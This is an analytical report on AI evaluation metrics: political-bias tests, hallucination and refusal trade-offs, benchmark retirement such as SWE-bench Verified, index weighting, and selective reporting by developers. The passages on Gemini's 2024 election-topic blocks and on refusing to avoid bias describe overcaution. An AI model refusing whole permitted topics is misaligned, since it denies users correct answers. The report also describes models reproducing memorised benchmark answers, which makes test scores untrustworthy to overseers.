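A model could score 100% on even-handedness and 0% on opposing perspectives by arguing equally hard for whichever side the user picked, with no caveats. A model that refused both prompts in every pair would be equally unhelpful to both sides, so an even-handedness score means little without the refusal rate.

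The middle score is harder to interpret. Anthropic presents a higher figure as a sign that a model considers counterarguments more often. But ratings of 4 and 5 both raise the score, and the grader's scale defines a 5 as a reply that hedges so much that its position is difficult to make out. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 46%, and someone who asked it for a persuasive essay may not have wanted that much hedging.

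Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness judgements when both graded the same sample, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But most pairs were even-handed, which makes agreement by chance more likely. Two graders that each labelled 90% of pairs even-handed at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0 when graders agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It was 0.55 for the two models.

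GPT-5 and Claude disagreed most when grading Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies in which one merely said that the issue was complex and that people had different perspectives. Claude failed such pairs because the user hadn't received what they asked for. A vague reply can therefore count as neutral or as biased depending on the grader.

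Anthropic ran its own models with the instructions used on its website, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic had recently updated those instructions to ask for even-handedness. This probably favoured Claude, since Anthropic says such instructions make an appreciable difference. Gemini still came first, by a margin that Anthropic considers too small to matter.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

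A month earlier, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) had described a test that grades one reply at a time. The test has about 500 prompts covering 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from liberal and charged to conservative and charged. On immigration, the neutral version is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged liberal version contains the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative version includes the claim that the country is being invaded.

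A grader model, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five faults:

- User invalidation dismisses the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting their words in scare quotes.
- User escalation repeats and amplifies the slant of the prompt.
- Personal political expression presents a political opinion as the model's own.
- Asymmetric coverage leaves out a legitimate perspective when the user hasn't asked for just one side.
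- Political refusal declines a political question without a valid reason under the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models.

The grader combines these into a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. It is so strict that even OpenAI's own reference answers score above zero. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged prompts, particularly liberal ones, caused the most bias. The most common faults were personal opinions, asymmetric coverage and escalation, while refusals were rare.

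OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in real use show any sign of political bias. But most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one reply in 100 were political, 0.01% of all replies would be 1% of the political ones.

Other metrics reward some of these faults. Leaving out legitimate perspectives makes a reply shorter, and an angry user may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that matches their anger. The definition of refusal also depends on OpenAI's rules. If the company revised the Model Spec to permit more refusals, its models' bias scores could improve without any change in their replies.

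In *AI's Political Architecture*, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, criticises both tests because each company used its own model as the judge. A model may fail to detect a bias it shares, and people have little reason to trust a company that grades itself. He also reports that language models' judgements of political slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans.

### What readers see as slanted

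Hall's alternative is to ask those Americans. In 2025, he and two other political scientists, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They showed people the replies in pairs, without naming the models, and asked which way each reply leaned. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgements from 10,007 people.

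*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that participants thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a milder one in the models of seven. Participants perceived the most slant in OpenAI's models, four times as much as in Google's, which had the least. Models from xAI, Elon Musk's company, came second. When Hall and his colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models in late summer 2025, xAI's Grok came out furthest left.

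One question was about the death penalty. A model from Alibaba replied that abolition "promotes fairness" and left out victims' families and deterrence. Participants judged this reply, which resembles the first invented answer, to be left-leaning. Google's Gemini gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided, and participants judged its reply to be neutral.

The researchers then instructed models to be neutral. Participants, especially Republicans, saw less slant in the new replies. They also rated these replies higher in quality and were more willing to use the models that wrote them. However, the neutral replies used words such as "complex" and "sides" more often, and a reply can include those words without giving anyone's arguments.

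Ratings of perceived slant also don't show whether the slant comes from the reader's politics or the model's error. Harrison quotes Hall as saying that neutrality is "not a panacea", because users may find a false answer neutral or a true one biased. His example of misplaced neutrality is from February 2024, when someone asked Gemini whether Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more. Gemini replied that both were bad and that each person had to decide. Google quickly fixed that reply, but it might well have scored highly on a measure based only on slant.

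### Approval from both sides

A reply that everyone finds neutral can still be useless, so *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines neutrality by how much both sides approve of a reply. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the average approval of two opposing groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method first discards any reply if another one has higher approval from one group and at least as much from the other. The most neutral of the remaining replies is the one with the smallest gap, $|s_1 - s_2|$.

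The first step matters because two groups can dislike a reply equally. If both rated a refusal 0.2, the gap between their ratings would be zero, but the refusal would still rank below any reply that both groups rated higher.

Stray and colleagues tested this on 20 American issues, with prompts adapted from real Reddit posts. Five models answered as they normally would. GPT-5.4 also wrote one reply for each side and a balanced reply, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence on the trade-offs. The 7,434 participants gave their own position on an issue, then rated a reply without knowing which model had written it. The last column shows the share of issues on which each kind of reply was the most neutral by this definition.

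| Reply | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Most neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

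Grok's ordinary replies and GPT-5.4's balanced replies both had an average gap of 0.01, so a measure of slant alone would have scored them as equally neutral, but both sides liked GPT-5.4's balanced replies more than Grok's. When GPT-5.4 switched from ordinary to balanced replies, approval rose 8 points on the conservative side and fell 3 points on the liberal side.

Each side still preferred replies that took its own position, by about 6 points on average. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 points lower for the balanced reply than for the conservative one, and on police funding, liberals' approval was 14 points lower for the balanced reply than for the liberal one. Participants praised balanced replies less often for being clear and concise. They also complained more often that these replies invented a second side, and one wrote that there was no place for school vouchers.

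Hall, by contrast, reports that Democrats and Republicans both gave their highest quality ratings to replies without a slant. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because Hall's analysis counted a reply as unslanted if participants said it was, and people may be less inclined to see a slant in replies they like. Stray and colleagues assigned the slant when they generated the reply, which makes their estimate of how much balance lowers ratings more convincing.

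Approval from both sides is a form of user satisfaction, so it can reward inaccurate answers to factual questions. If one group believes that vaccines cause autism and another doesn't, the reply with the most equal approval might treat a settled question as open. Stray and colleagues avoided such questions by choosing only disputes about values. They expect that having to satisfy both sides would encourage accuracy, but they haven't tested this.

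### How a word limit looks like bias

In June 2026, The Washington Post asked chatbots more than two dozen political questions and told them to answer in 30 words. The newspaper based its test on the Stanford and Dartmouth researchers' method, and journalists labelled each reply as left, right or mixed, according to a Hungarian account, Világgazdaság's *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026). OpenAI's model gave only left-wing arguments in response to almost every question, while Gemini presented both sides more than 90% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 gave one-sided left-leaning answers in 43% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

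The first invented answer about the death penalty would fit within that limit, but the second would not. A LessWrong post, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, tested how much this mattered by repeating the experiment and removing the constraints one at a time. The original instructions gave results similar to the newspaper's. The table shows the share of replies with only left-leaning arguments.

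| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without questions about fringe positions | 15.8% | 0.0% |

None of the instructions mentioned politics. They set a word limit, asked for ninth-grade language and told the model not to give "the essay" a title. The model may have taken the word "essay" as a cue to argue for one side. A benchmark that limits or penalises length could therefore make a model look more partisan than it is in ordinary use.

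The last row uses a different set of questions, so it doesn't measure the effect of the prompt. One of the removed questions asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, an idea most Republicans also reject. A test that gives a model credit for arguing both sides of that question encourages false balance.

A reply can present both sides and still favor one. On the questions that remained, GPT-5.5 gave arguments from both sides in 81.1% of replies, but 72.6% of its replies showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. Language models did this grading too, and the post makes a political argument, although its code and data are public. The result is good evidence that the headline figure depends on the instructions, but weaker evidence of how far each model leans.

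### When a company blocks the topic

A company can avoid accusations of bias by having its chatbot refuse to discuss a whole subject. In 2024, Google restricted the election questions that Gemini would answer, which probably explains Gemini's refusals before that year's British general election.

A rule that blocks a whole topic ignores how likely the model is to be right. Suppose a chatbot would answer 85 of 100 factual questions about an election correctly, get 10 wrong and decline 5. Blocking the topic removes the 10 errors but also the 85 correct answers, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 8.5 times as much harm as a correct one does good. That could be true of a wrong date for polling day, but it is less likely for a wrong number of seats in a parliament.

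When a rule blocks all election questions, accuracy and the error rate on those questions both drop to zero, and replies get shorter. Selective accuracy across all subjects may rise, because the blocked questions no longer count as attempts. Readers will probably see little slant if the rule treats all parties alike. If it blocked questions about one candidate but not the same questions about a rival, the refusals would be biased.

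Anthropic's refusal rate and OpenAI's refusal category are both meant to detect this kind of neutrality, but they can do so only if the test is run on the product people use, because a company can add the restriction to its app without changing the underlying model.

From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcast stations to present contrasting views on controversial issues. Critics argued, as Hall recounts, that many stations avoided controversy so that they wouldn't have to give time to everyone. A developer who penalises one-sided answers but not refusals gives a model the same incentive to avoid controversial questions.

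### Calibration without an agreed answer

If a model gives 90% as its confidence that the death penalty is wrong, no event could show whether 90% was too high, because a value judgement has no outcome.

Some disputed questions eventually get an answer. An evaluator can ask a model for the probability that fewer states will allow executions in 2030, wait for the outcome, and compute a Brier score from many such forecasts, but by then the developer will have replaced the model several times. Questions that resolve within weeks give faster results but are often not the ones people argue about. The causal questions behind most policy disputes may never resolve. If a state abolishes the death penalty and murders increase, nobody can observe how many there would have been if it had kept the penalty.

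Expert opinion is available sooner. Suppose that 60% of the researchers in a survey think executions don't deter murder and 40% think they do. If a model gives the first view a probability of q, its average squared error against the researchers' votes is

$$0.6(1-q)^2 + 0.4q^2 = (q-0.6)^2 + 0.24.$$

The error is smallest when q is 60%, so this score rewards a model for reporting how divided the field is. It would penalise a confident answer here, and it would also penalise a reply that presents two equal sides when 98% of experts agree.

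But the share of experts who hold a view isn't the probability that the view is correct. If 100 researchers were each 60% sure that executions don't deter murder, all 100 would vote that way, and the target would be 100% instead of 60%. Asking the researchers for probabilities would fix this, though someone would still have to decide whether to survey criminologists, economists or police chiefs. A model that matches the experts will also be wrong whenever they are. And a survey of experts on whether any crime deserves death would only measure their values.

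An evaluator can still test how well a model can estimate the extent of disagreement. Polls estimate the share of Americans who support the death penalty, for example, so an evaluator can score a model's confidence about that share as on any other factual question. A model that puts support at 10% when polls put it near half will probably treat a common view as a fringe one and leave it out.

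## How do organisations decide which metrics to keep reporting?

Different models can come first on accuracy, abstention, length, calibration and approval, so whoever chooses the measures has some influence over which model looks best. Laboratories choose what goes into the report on a new model. Benchmark makers choose how to score and weight their tests, and auditors choose which replies count as failures. They all revise these choices, and often have to, because a test that separated good models from bad ones two years ago may no longer do so. But a revision can also hide a result that got worse.

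### Reasons to drop a measure

An organisation may stop reporting a benchmark because the best models have nearly reached its maximum score (saturation), or because its questions appeared in the models' training data (contamination). The questions or the answer key may be faulty, the test may cost too much to run, or someone may have made a better one. An organisation may also drop a benchmark because its latest result is embarrassing, but companies are unlikely to admit this, so outsiders have to infer it.

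| Reason | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The best models' scores bunch just below the highest score a perfect model could get | Scores still differ widely |
| Contamination | Models can recite test items, and do worse on new questions of the same kind | Models score the same on public and private questions |
| Faulty questions | Independent reviewers find the same faults | Reviewers find few faults, or equally many in the replacement |
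| Cost | The organisation drops the test for every model, or switches to a smaller sample | The test is cheap |
| A better measure | The organisation reports both measures for the same models | The two measures never appear together |
| An unflattering result | The measure disappears just as the company's new model does worse on it | The company has kept publishing the measure after bad results |

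Cost is a more plausible reason for dropping some tests than others. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) reports that running the Holistic Agentic Leaderboard once, with nine models on nine benchmarks, cost $40,000. Testing GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark cost $26,000 at its most efficient reasoning setting. The paper also cites an estimate that the cost of benchmarking leading models rises by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. A few thousand one-line factual questions cost far less to run, so cost would be a weak reason for dropping a test like SimpleQA.

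Benchmark makers sometimes have to change a test. Artificial Analysis replaced the model that graded AA-Omniscience in the first half of 2026 because the old grader, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, had been deprecated.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI gave unusually detailed reasons for abandoning SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs for models to fix. The company had created the set in 2024 by hiring engineers to review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and discard the faulty ones. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, many tests rejected correct fixes, and models had seen some of the answers in training.

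OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

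The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that a model had trouble with. The 82 faulty problems are 16% of the full 500. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%, so a benchmark can be saturated at 81%, the best score at the time.

Some models seemed to use information that wasn't in the problem descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model recalled in its reasoning that the software's developers had added it around version 4.1. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had improved over the previous six months.

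OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. This is good evidence that the models had seen the material, but it doesn't show how many points each one gained from it.

Independent work supports the complaint about faulty tests. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to look for faults in 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Their system flagged both problems that OpenAI gave as examples, without access to OpenAI's post. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, but it kept a version of 484 problems that work on its own computers. Keeping a measure with a warning, instead of retiring it, preserves the comparison with older models.

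Wang and colleagues found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks they audited, ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment. These rates are rough. They tested their system, running on an older Claude model, against repairs that the makers of another benchmark had made independently. It found two-thirds of the known faults. At least 58% of its findings matched a repair, and some of the rest were real faults that the makers had missed. Even so, an organisation that wanted an excuse to drop an inconvenient benchmark could probably find faulty questions in most benchmarks. Faults are a good explanation for dropping a benchmark only if they are serious enough to change the results.

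OpenAI may also have had a competitive reason to drop SWE-bench Verified. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on it than its results on other tests predicted, so OpenAI was giving up a test that suited a rival. Still, the faults OpenAI cited would have justified the decision whichever company was ahead.

### How Artificial Analysis weighs errors

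A benchmark maker can also keep a measure and change how much it counts. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several tests into one score out of 100. Two of its components, accuracy and the non-hallucination rate, come from AA-Omniscience. The non-hallucination rate is one minus the hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of replies that were not correct.

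Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines to answer 40. Its accuracy is 50% and its non-hallucination rate is 80%. If it guesses on all 40 and gets 10 of them right, its accuracy rises to 60%, but its non-hallucination rate falls to zero because every reply that isn't correct is now wrong. The table shows how guessing would change its index score.

| Index version | Weight of accuracy | Weight of non-hallucination | Change in index from guessing |
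|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (January 2026) | 6.25% | 6.25% | −4.4 points |
| 4.1 (June 2026) | 8% | 4% | −2.4 points |
| 4.2 (September 2026) to 5.0.1 (November 2026) | 10% | 5% | −3.0 points |

The index still penalises this guessing, but less than it did at the start of 2026. The penalty was smallest in version 4.1, then grew only because the index gave AA-Omniscience as a whole more weight. As a share of the points available from that benchmark, the penalty fell from 35% to 20% in June and has stayed there.

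Equal weights could lower a model's score for guessing correctly, so the change in weights does not necessarily mean that Artificial Analysis has become more lenient on guessing. If the model in the example had got all 40 extra questions right, it would have had 90 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, but its non-hallucination rate would still have dropped to zero. Its score would have fallen by 2.5 points under version 4.0. Under the current weights, its score would stay the same, which is less perverse but still does not fairly reward the improvement.

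The problem also occurs with real models. On the revised questions, Claude Fable 5.1 answers about 68% correctly and 22% incorrectly. If it declined one fewer question in every hundred and answered that question correctly, it would gain 0.10 index points for accuracy and lose 0.11 for non-hallucination. The net score (correct answers minus wrong ones) avoids this, since another correct answer always raises it. An index that used the net score as its single component would be simpler to interpret, though it would always deduct one point for an error.

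Artificial Analysis keeps a public history of these versions, so anyone can check the arithmetic. It says it changed the weights in June to emphasise agentic tasks, in which models work through several steps with tools, but it does not explain why accuracy counts twice as much as non-hallucination. For most removed benchmarks, the history gives the date of removal but no reason.

Removing saturated questions also affects some measures more than others. Suppose a model answers 60 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. If Artificial Analysis removes 20 of the questions it answered correctly, the model's accuracy falls from 60% to 50% and its net score from 50 to 37.5. Its hallucination rate stays at 25% because the calculation excludes correct answers. Artificial Analysis plots each model's net score on the old and new questions and warns that the drop comes from the dataset, so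 readers are unlikely to mistake it for a decline in the models.

Even a small benchmark update can change some models' scores more than others. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis switched three tests to a new grader and updated a fourth. The company reports that most scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points with no change to the model (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Artificial Analysis then applied the update to all its published scores. Otherwise, anyone comparing Muse Spark's new score with a rival's old one could have mistaken the effect of the update for an improvement in the model.

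### Style as a separate score

Artificial Analysis has also added AA-PersonalityBench, which measures how models communicate and leaves out correctness. A judge assesses 30 personality traits, which the company combines into eight indexes, and the test also measures 21 characteristics of the models' communication. An earlier project, *Feedback Forensics* (2025), defines a personality trait as anything about a model's replies that distinguishes them from other models' replies and that people don't usually consider a capability. Writing style qualifies under this definition, but coding skill doesn't.

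Separate scores let a reader see that one model is warmer and another more accurate without first deciding how much warmth should count. Arena's style control is meant to remove the effect of style from votes, but a mistake in that correction can change the ranking, a risk that a separate style score avoids.

Changing a model's style can affect its accuracy. In an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, training models to be warm raised their error rates by 7.4 percentage points on average. A developer who improved a style score this way would see the increase in errors only by running an accuracy test on the same version of the model. Ideally, the prompts would include emotional remarks, since those made the difference in error rates larger. Some features also belong in both kinds of test. For example, "I'm not sure" affects the tone of an answer and how far the reader should trust it.

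### What developers have published

Developers report these measures in many different forms. The table lists some of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published in 2025 and 2026. A measure missing from the table may well appear in another document.

| Document | Test | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 system card (2025) | SimpleQA | Accuracy; wrong answers as a share of all questions |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 system card (2025) | Ordinary ChatGPT traffic | Share of claims that contain an error |
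| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Instant system card (2026) | Three sets of difficult prompts | Share of claims that contain an error; share of replies with at least one |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Instant system card (2026) | HealthBench | Raw score; length-adjusted score; average length |
| Anthropic, political bias test (2025) | Paired political prompts | Even-handedness; opposing perspectives; refusals |
| Google, SimpleQA Verified (2025) | Cleaned SimpleQA questions | Coverage; accuracy; selective accuracy |

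The error rates in OpenAI's rows can't form a single series, even though they are all called "hallucination rate". If a company reported a 26% error rate on SimpleQA for one model and a 5% rate per claim for the next, the second model might be better, worse or the same. SimpleQA's questions are also harder than most of what people ask ChatGPT, and the difficult prompts in the 2026 card are a third kind of sample.

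A change in tool access makes scores over time just as hard to compare. Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate on HalluHard. A developer that tested one model without search and its successor with search could report a large improvement even if the two models were identical, so developers have to state which tools each model had.

The table has no figures for calibration or satisfaction. OpenAI published a calibration error for GPT-4 in 2023, but the best-known recent calibration figures come from Scale AI's leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam. Companies have plenty of satisfaction data, and OpenAI wrote that users seemed to like the GPT-4o update it later withdrew. Companies may keep this data private because it is commercially sensitive, hard to interpret outside the company, or looks bad, but nobody can tell which from its absence.

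### Do developers report selectively?

A developer can mislead readers using only true figures. Suppose a model's scores on 20 benchmarks vary around its general level with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the developer publishes only the best five, their average will be about 3.6 points above that level. The developer can also choose which measure to report from a single benchmark. On SimpleQA, a company could advertise o4-mini's higher accuracy or gpt-5-thinking-mini's lower error rate, depending on which model it was launching.

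Cummins-Mburu and colleagues argue that developers report metrics selectively, because they write their own model reports and can leave out tests on which a model did badly. They note that Anthropic highlighted four specialised benchmarks when it released Claude Fable 5, including BioMysteryBench, which it had built itself. They add that Google reported 71.8% for a Gemini model on the exam MMLU in 2023, while outside researchers got 65.2% with the same number of worked examples in the prompt. These cases show that developers can report selectively and that their figures can be hard to reproduce, but not that a company withheld a result it disliked.

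The Foundation Model Transparency Index, introduced in 2023, rates how much developers disclose. According to Cummins-Mburu and colleagues, it covers far more than test results, including computing methods, labour practices and effects on the world. A developer's overall rating is therefore a poor guide to whether it reports benchmarks selectively. Even a low rating for evaluations would show only that information was missing.

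Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence of how little outsiders can check. In *Evaluation Cards*, they collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different prompts, settings or model versions could explain many of those differences, but the reports seldom include enough detail to find out, and at least one basic setting was missing in 96.5% of cases.

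Where developers and outsiders had both reported a result, the developers supplied none of the required settings and the outsiders supplied 16.6% of them. This looks more like a habit of poor documentation than an attempt to hide particular results, since a company hiding its failures would have no reason to omit the settings for its successes too.

Statistical methods could in principle detect selective reporting. Ho and colleagues, most of whom work at Epoch AI, fitted a model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. It gives each AI model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicts

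$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}.$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The predictions fit fairly well, with an average R² of 0.81 (1 would be perfect) on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. In the largest exceptions, Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for images.

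Specialisation gives a company an innocent reason to feature some benchmarks over others, but it also makes the choice matter more. An estimate of a model's capability can fit the published scores well even if the developer published only its better results, because those results raise the estimate. Someone would have to run the benchmarks the developer left out to detect the overestimate.

OpenAI has also published results that don't flatter it. Its October 2025 addendum shows that ChatGPT's default model was slightly less accurate and made more errors than the August version. Its GPT-5.5 Instant card includes raw HealthBench scores on which an older model did better. These examples count against the idea that the company hides every decline, but outsiders can't infer much from them about how often it does so, because they can't see unpublished results.

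### Ways to make changes easier to check

Better documentation would fix the easiest part of the problem. Reuel and colleagues propose Evaluation Cards, which combine information about a benchmark, the test run and the model in one record. The cards trace each score through five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite such as the Artificial Analysis index, a single benchmark, a subset of its questions and the exact metric. For example, a reader can trace a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" to its accuracy on the advanced questions of MATH-500, as run by Artificial Analysis. The card would also show which definition of "hallucination rate" a score uses.

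The cards also show who reported a result and flag missing settings, incomplete documentation, and differences between reports. Software fills them in from existing sources, which matters because developers have largely ignored earlier forms that they had to complete by hand. But software can only collect what someone has published, so a card can show that a report omits a setting but cannot reveal a test that the company never mentioned.

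A developer can address that gap by publishing a list of benchmarks, with versions, prompts, tools, graders and scoring rules, before it tests the finished model, and then reporting every result on the list. Reuel and colleagues include such preregistration in their framework but leave it to separate systems, since it records a decision rather than a result. The list would need to be public well before launch, because a company that has already run the tests privately can register only the ones it passed. Reusing the previous model's list would be simpler and harder to game.

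Developers who keep a fixed list also need a way to retire bad tests, or they would still be reporting SWE-bench Verified years from now. They could allow a change only if they announce it before seeing the new model's results and give a reason that others can check. OpenAI has made a related but looser commitment to let concerns about hallucination or personality block a launch.

An organisation can make a change of measure less disruptive by running the old and new versions on the same models for a while, so that readers can separate changes in the test from changes in the models. For example, under Ho and colleagues' formula, a model with a capability of 1.5 would score 73% on an old benchmark with a difficulty of 1 and 27% on a replacement with a difficulty of 2, if both benchmarks have a slope of 2. Without an overlap period, that drop would look like a decline in the model's capability.

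Sebastian Raschka, who maintains an online gallery of model designs, lists Artificial Analysis scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 side by side to preserve comparisons between models. On 2 November 2026, only 15 of the 87 models in his gallery with a page at Artificial Analysis had a total score under version 5.0, so replacing the old scores would have removed most of the comparisons. Scoring models under both versions costs money, and older models eventually become unavailable, so the overlap can't continue indefinitely.

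Repeated testing helps because a model can change after its launch report. GardenBench runs just over 100 everyday tasks on leading models every day, for less than $50 a run. In two weeks of August 2026, the top three models often changed places. Much of that movement may be chance, since one different answer moves a score by about a point. A decline that lasted for weeks would still stand out from the daily noise.

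Finally, organisations can publish opposing measures together. AA-Omniscience reports accuracy, hallucination rate and net score, so a reader can see whether a model improved by knowing more or by declining more. NewsGuard's fail rate hides this difference when it appears alone, because it counts refusals and false claims together. Some tests combine quality and error more strictly. In Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, work that contains a serious hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. That may suit law firms, but a zero could come from an invented case or a forgotten clause, so the hallucination rate needs to appear separately.

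### The smallest useful set of figures

Twelve figures would be enough to show the main trade-offs, as long as the organisation measures each group on the same questions, with the same model version and tools.

| Trade-off | Figures to publish |
|---|---|
| Answering or declining | Share correct; share wrong; share correct when the model must answer everything |
| Sounding sure or being right | Calibration error and AUROC, both measured when the model must answer everything |
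| Brevity or completeness | Median length; supported claims per reply; false claims per reply |
| Pleasing users or informing them | Approval of correct replies; approval of wrong replies |
| Taking a side or satisfying both | Approval from each of two opposing groups |

The model with 50 correct answers, 10 wrong and 40 declined illustrates the first row. If it gets 60 right when it must answer everything, only 10 of the 40 declined answers would have been right, so declining them was reasonable under most penalties. If it gets 85 right, 35 of the 40 would have been right, and its caution deprived users of many correct answers. The share declined needs no separate figure because it is whatever remains after the correct and wrong answers.

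The second row also uses forced answers, so that models that often abstain and models that rarely do are compared on the same questions. Collecting the confidence scores does not necessarily require a new test. The standard prompt for Humanity's Last Exam includes a request for a confidence score with every answer. Artificial Analysis used that prompt unchanged, although its index counted only whether the answers were correct.

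For long answers, counts of correct and incorrect claims are more useful than the percentage that are correct, because they show whether a shorter reply removed mistakes, useful facts or both. On contested questions, a refusal rate would help but isn't essential, since a model that often refuses should get low approval from people on both sides.

Separate approval rates for correct and wrong replies are the hardest pair of metrics to obtain, because someone has to check a sample of rated replies for accuracy. If users rate wrong replies nearly as highly as correct ones, a drop in accuracy won't reliably show up in their ratings. A new version that raises approval only for wrong replies has become more persuasive without becoming more useful. Outside researchers can measure both rates with volunteers, but only the developer can measure them among the people who use its product every day.
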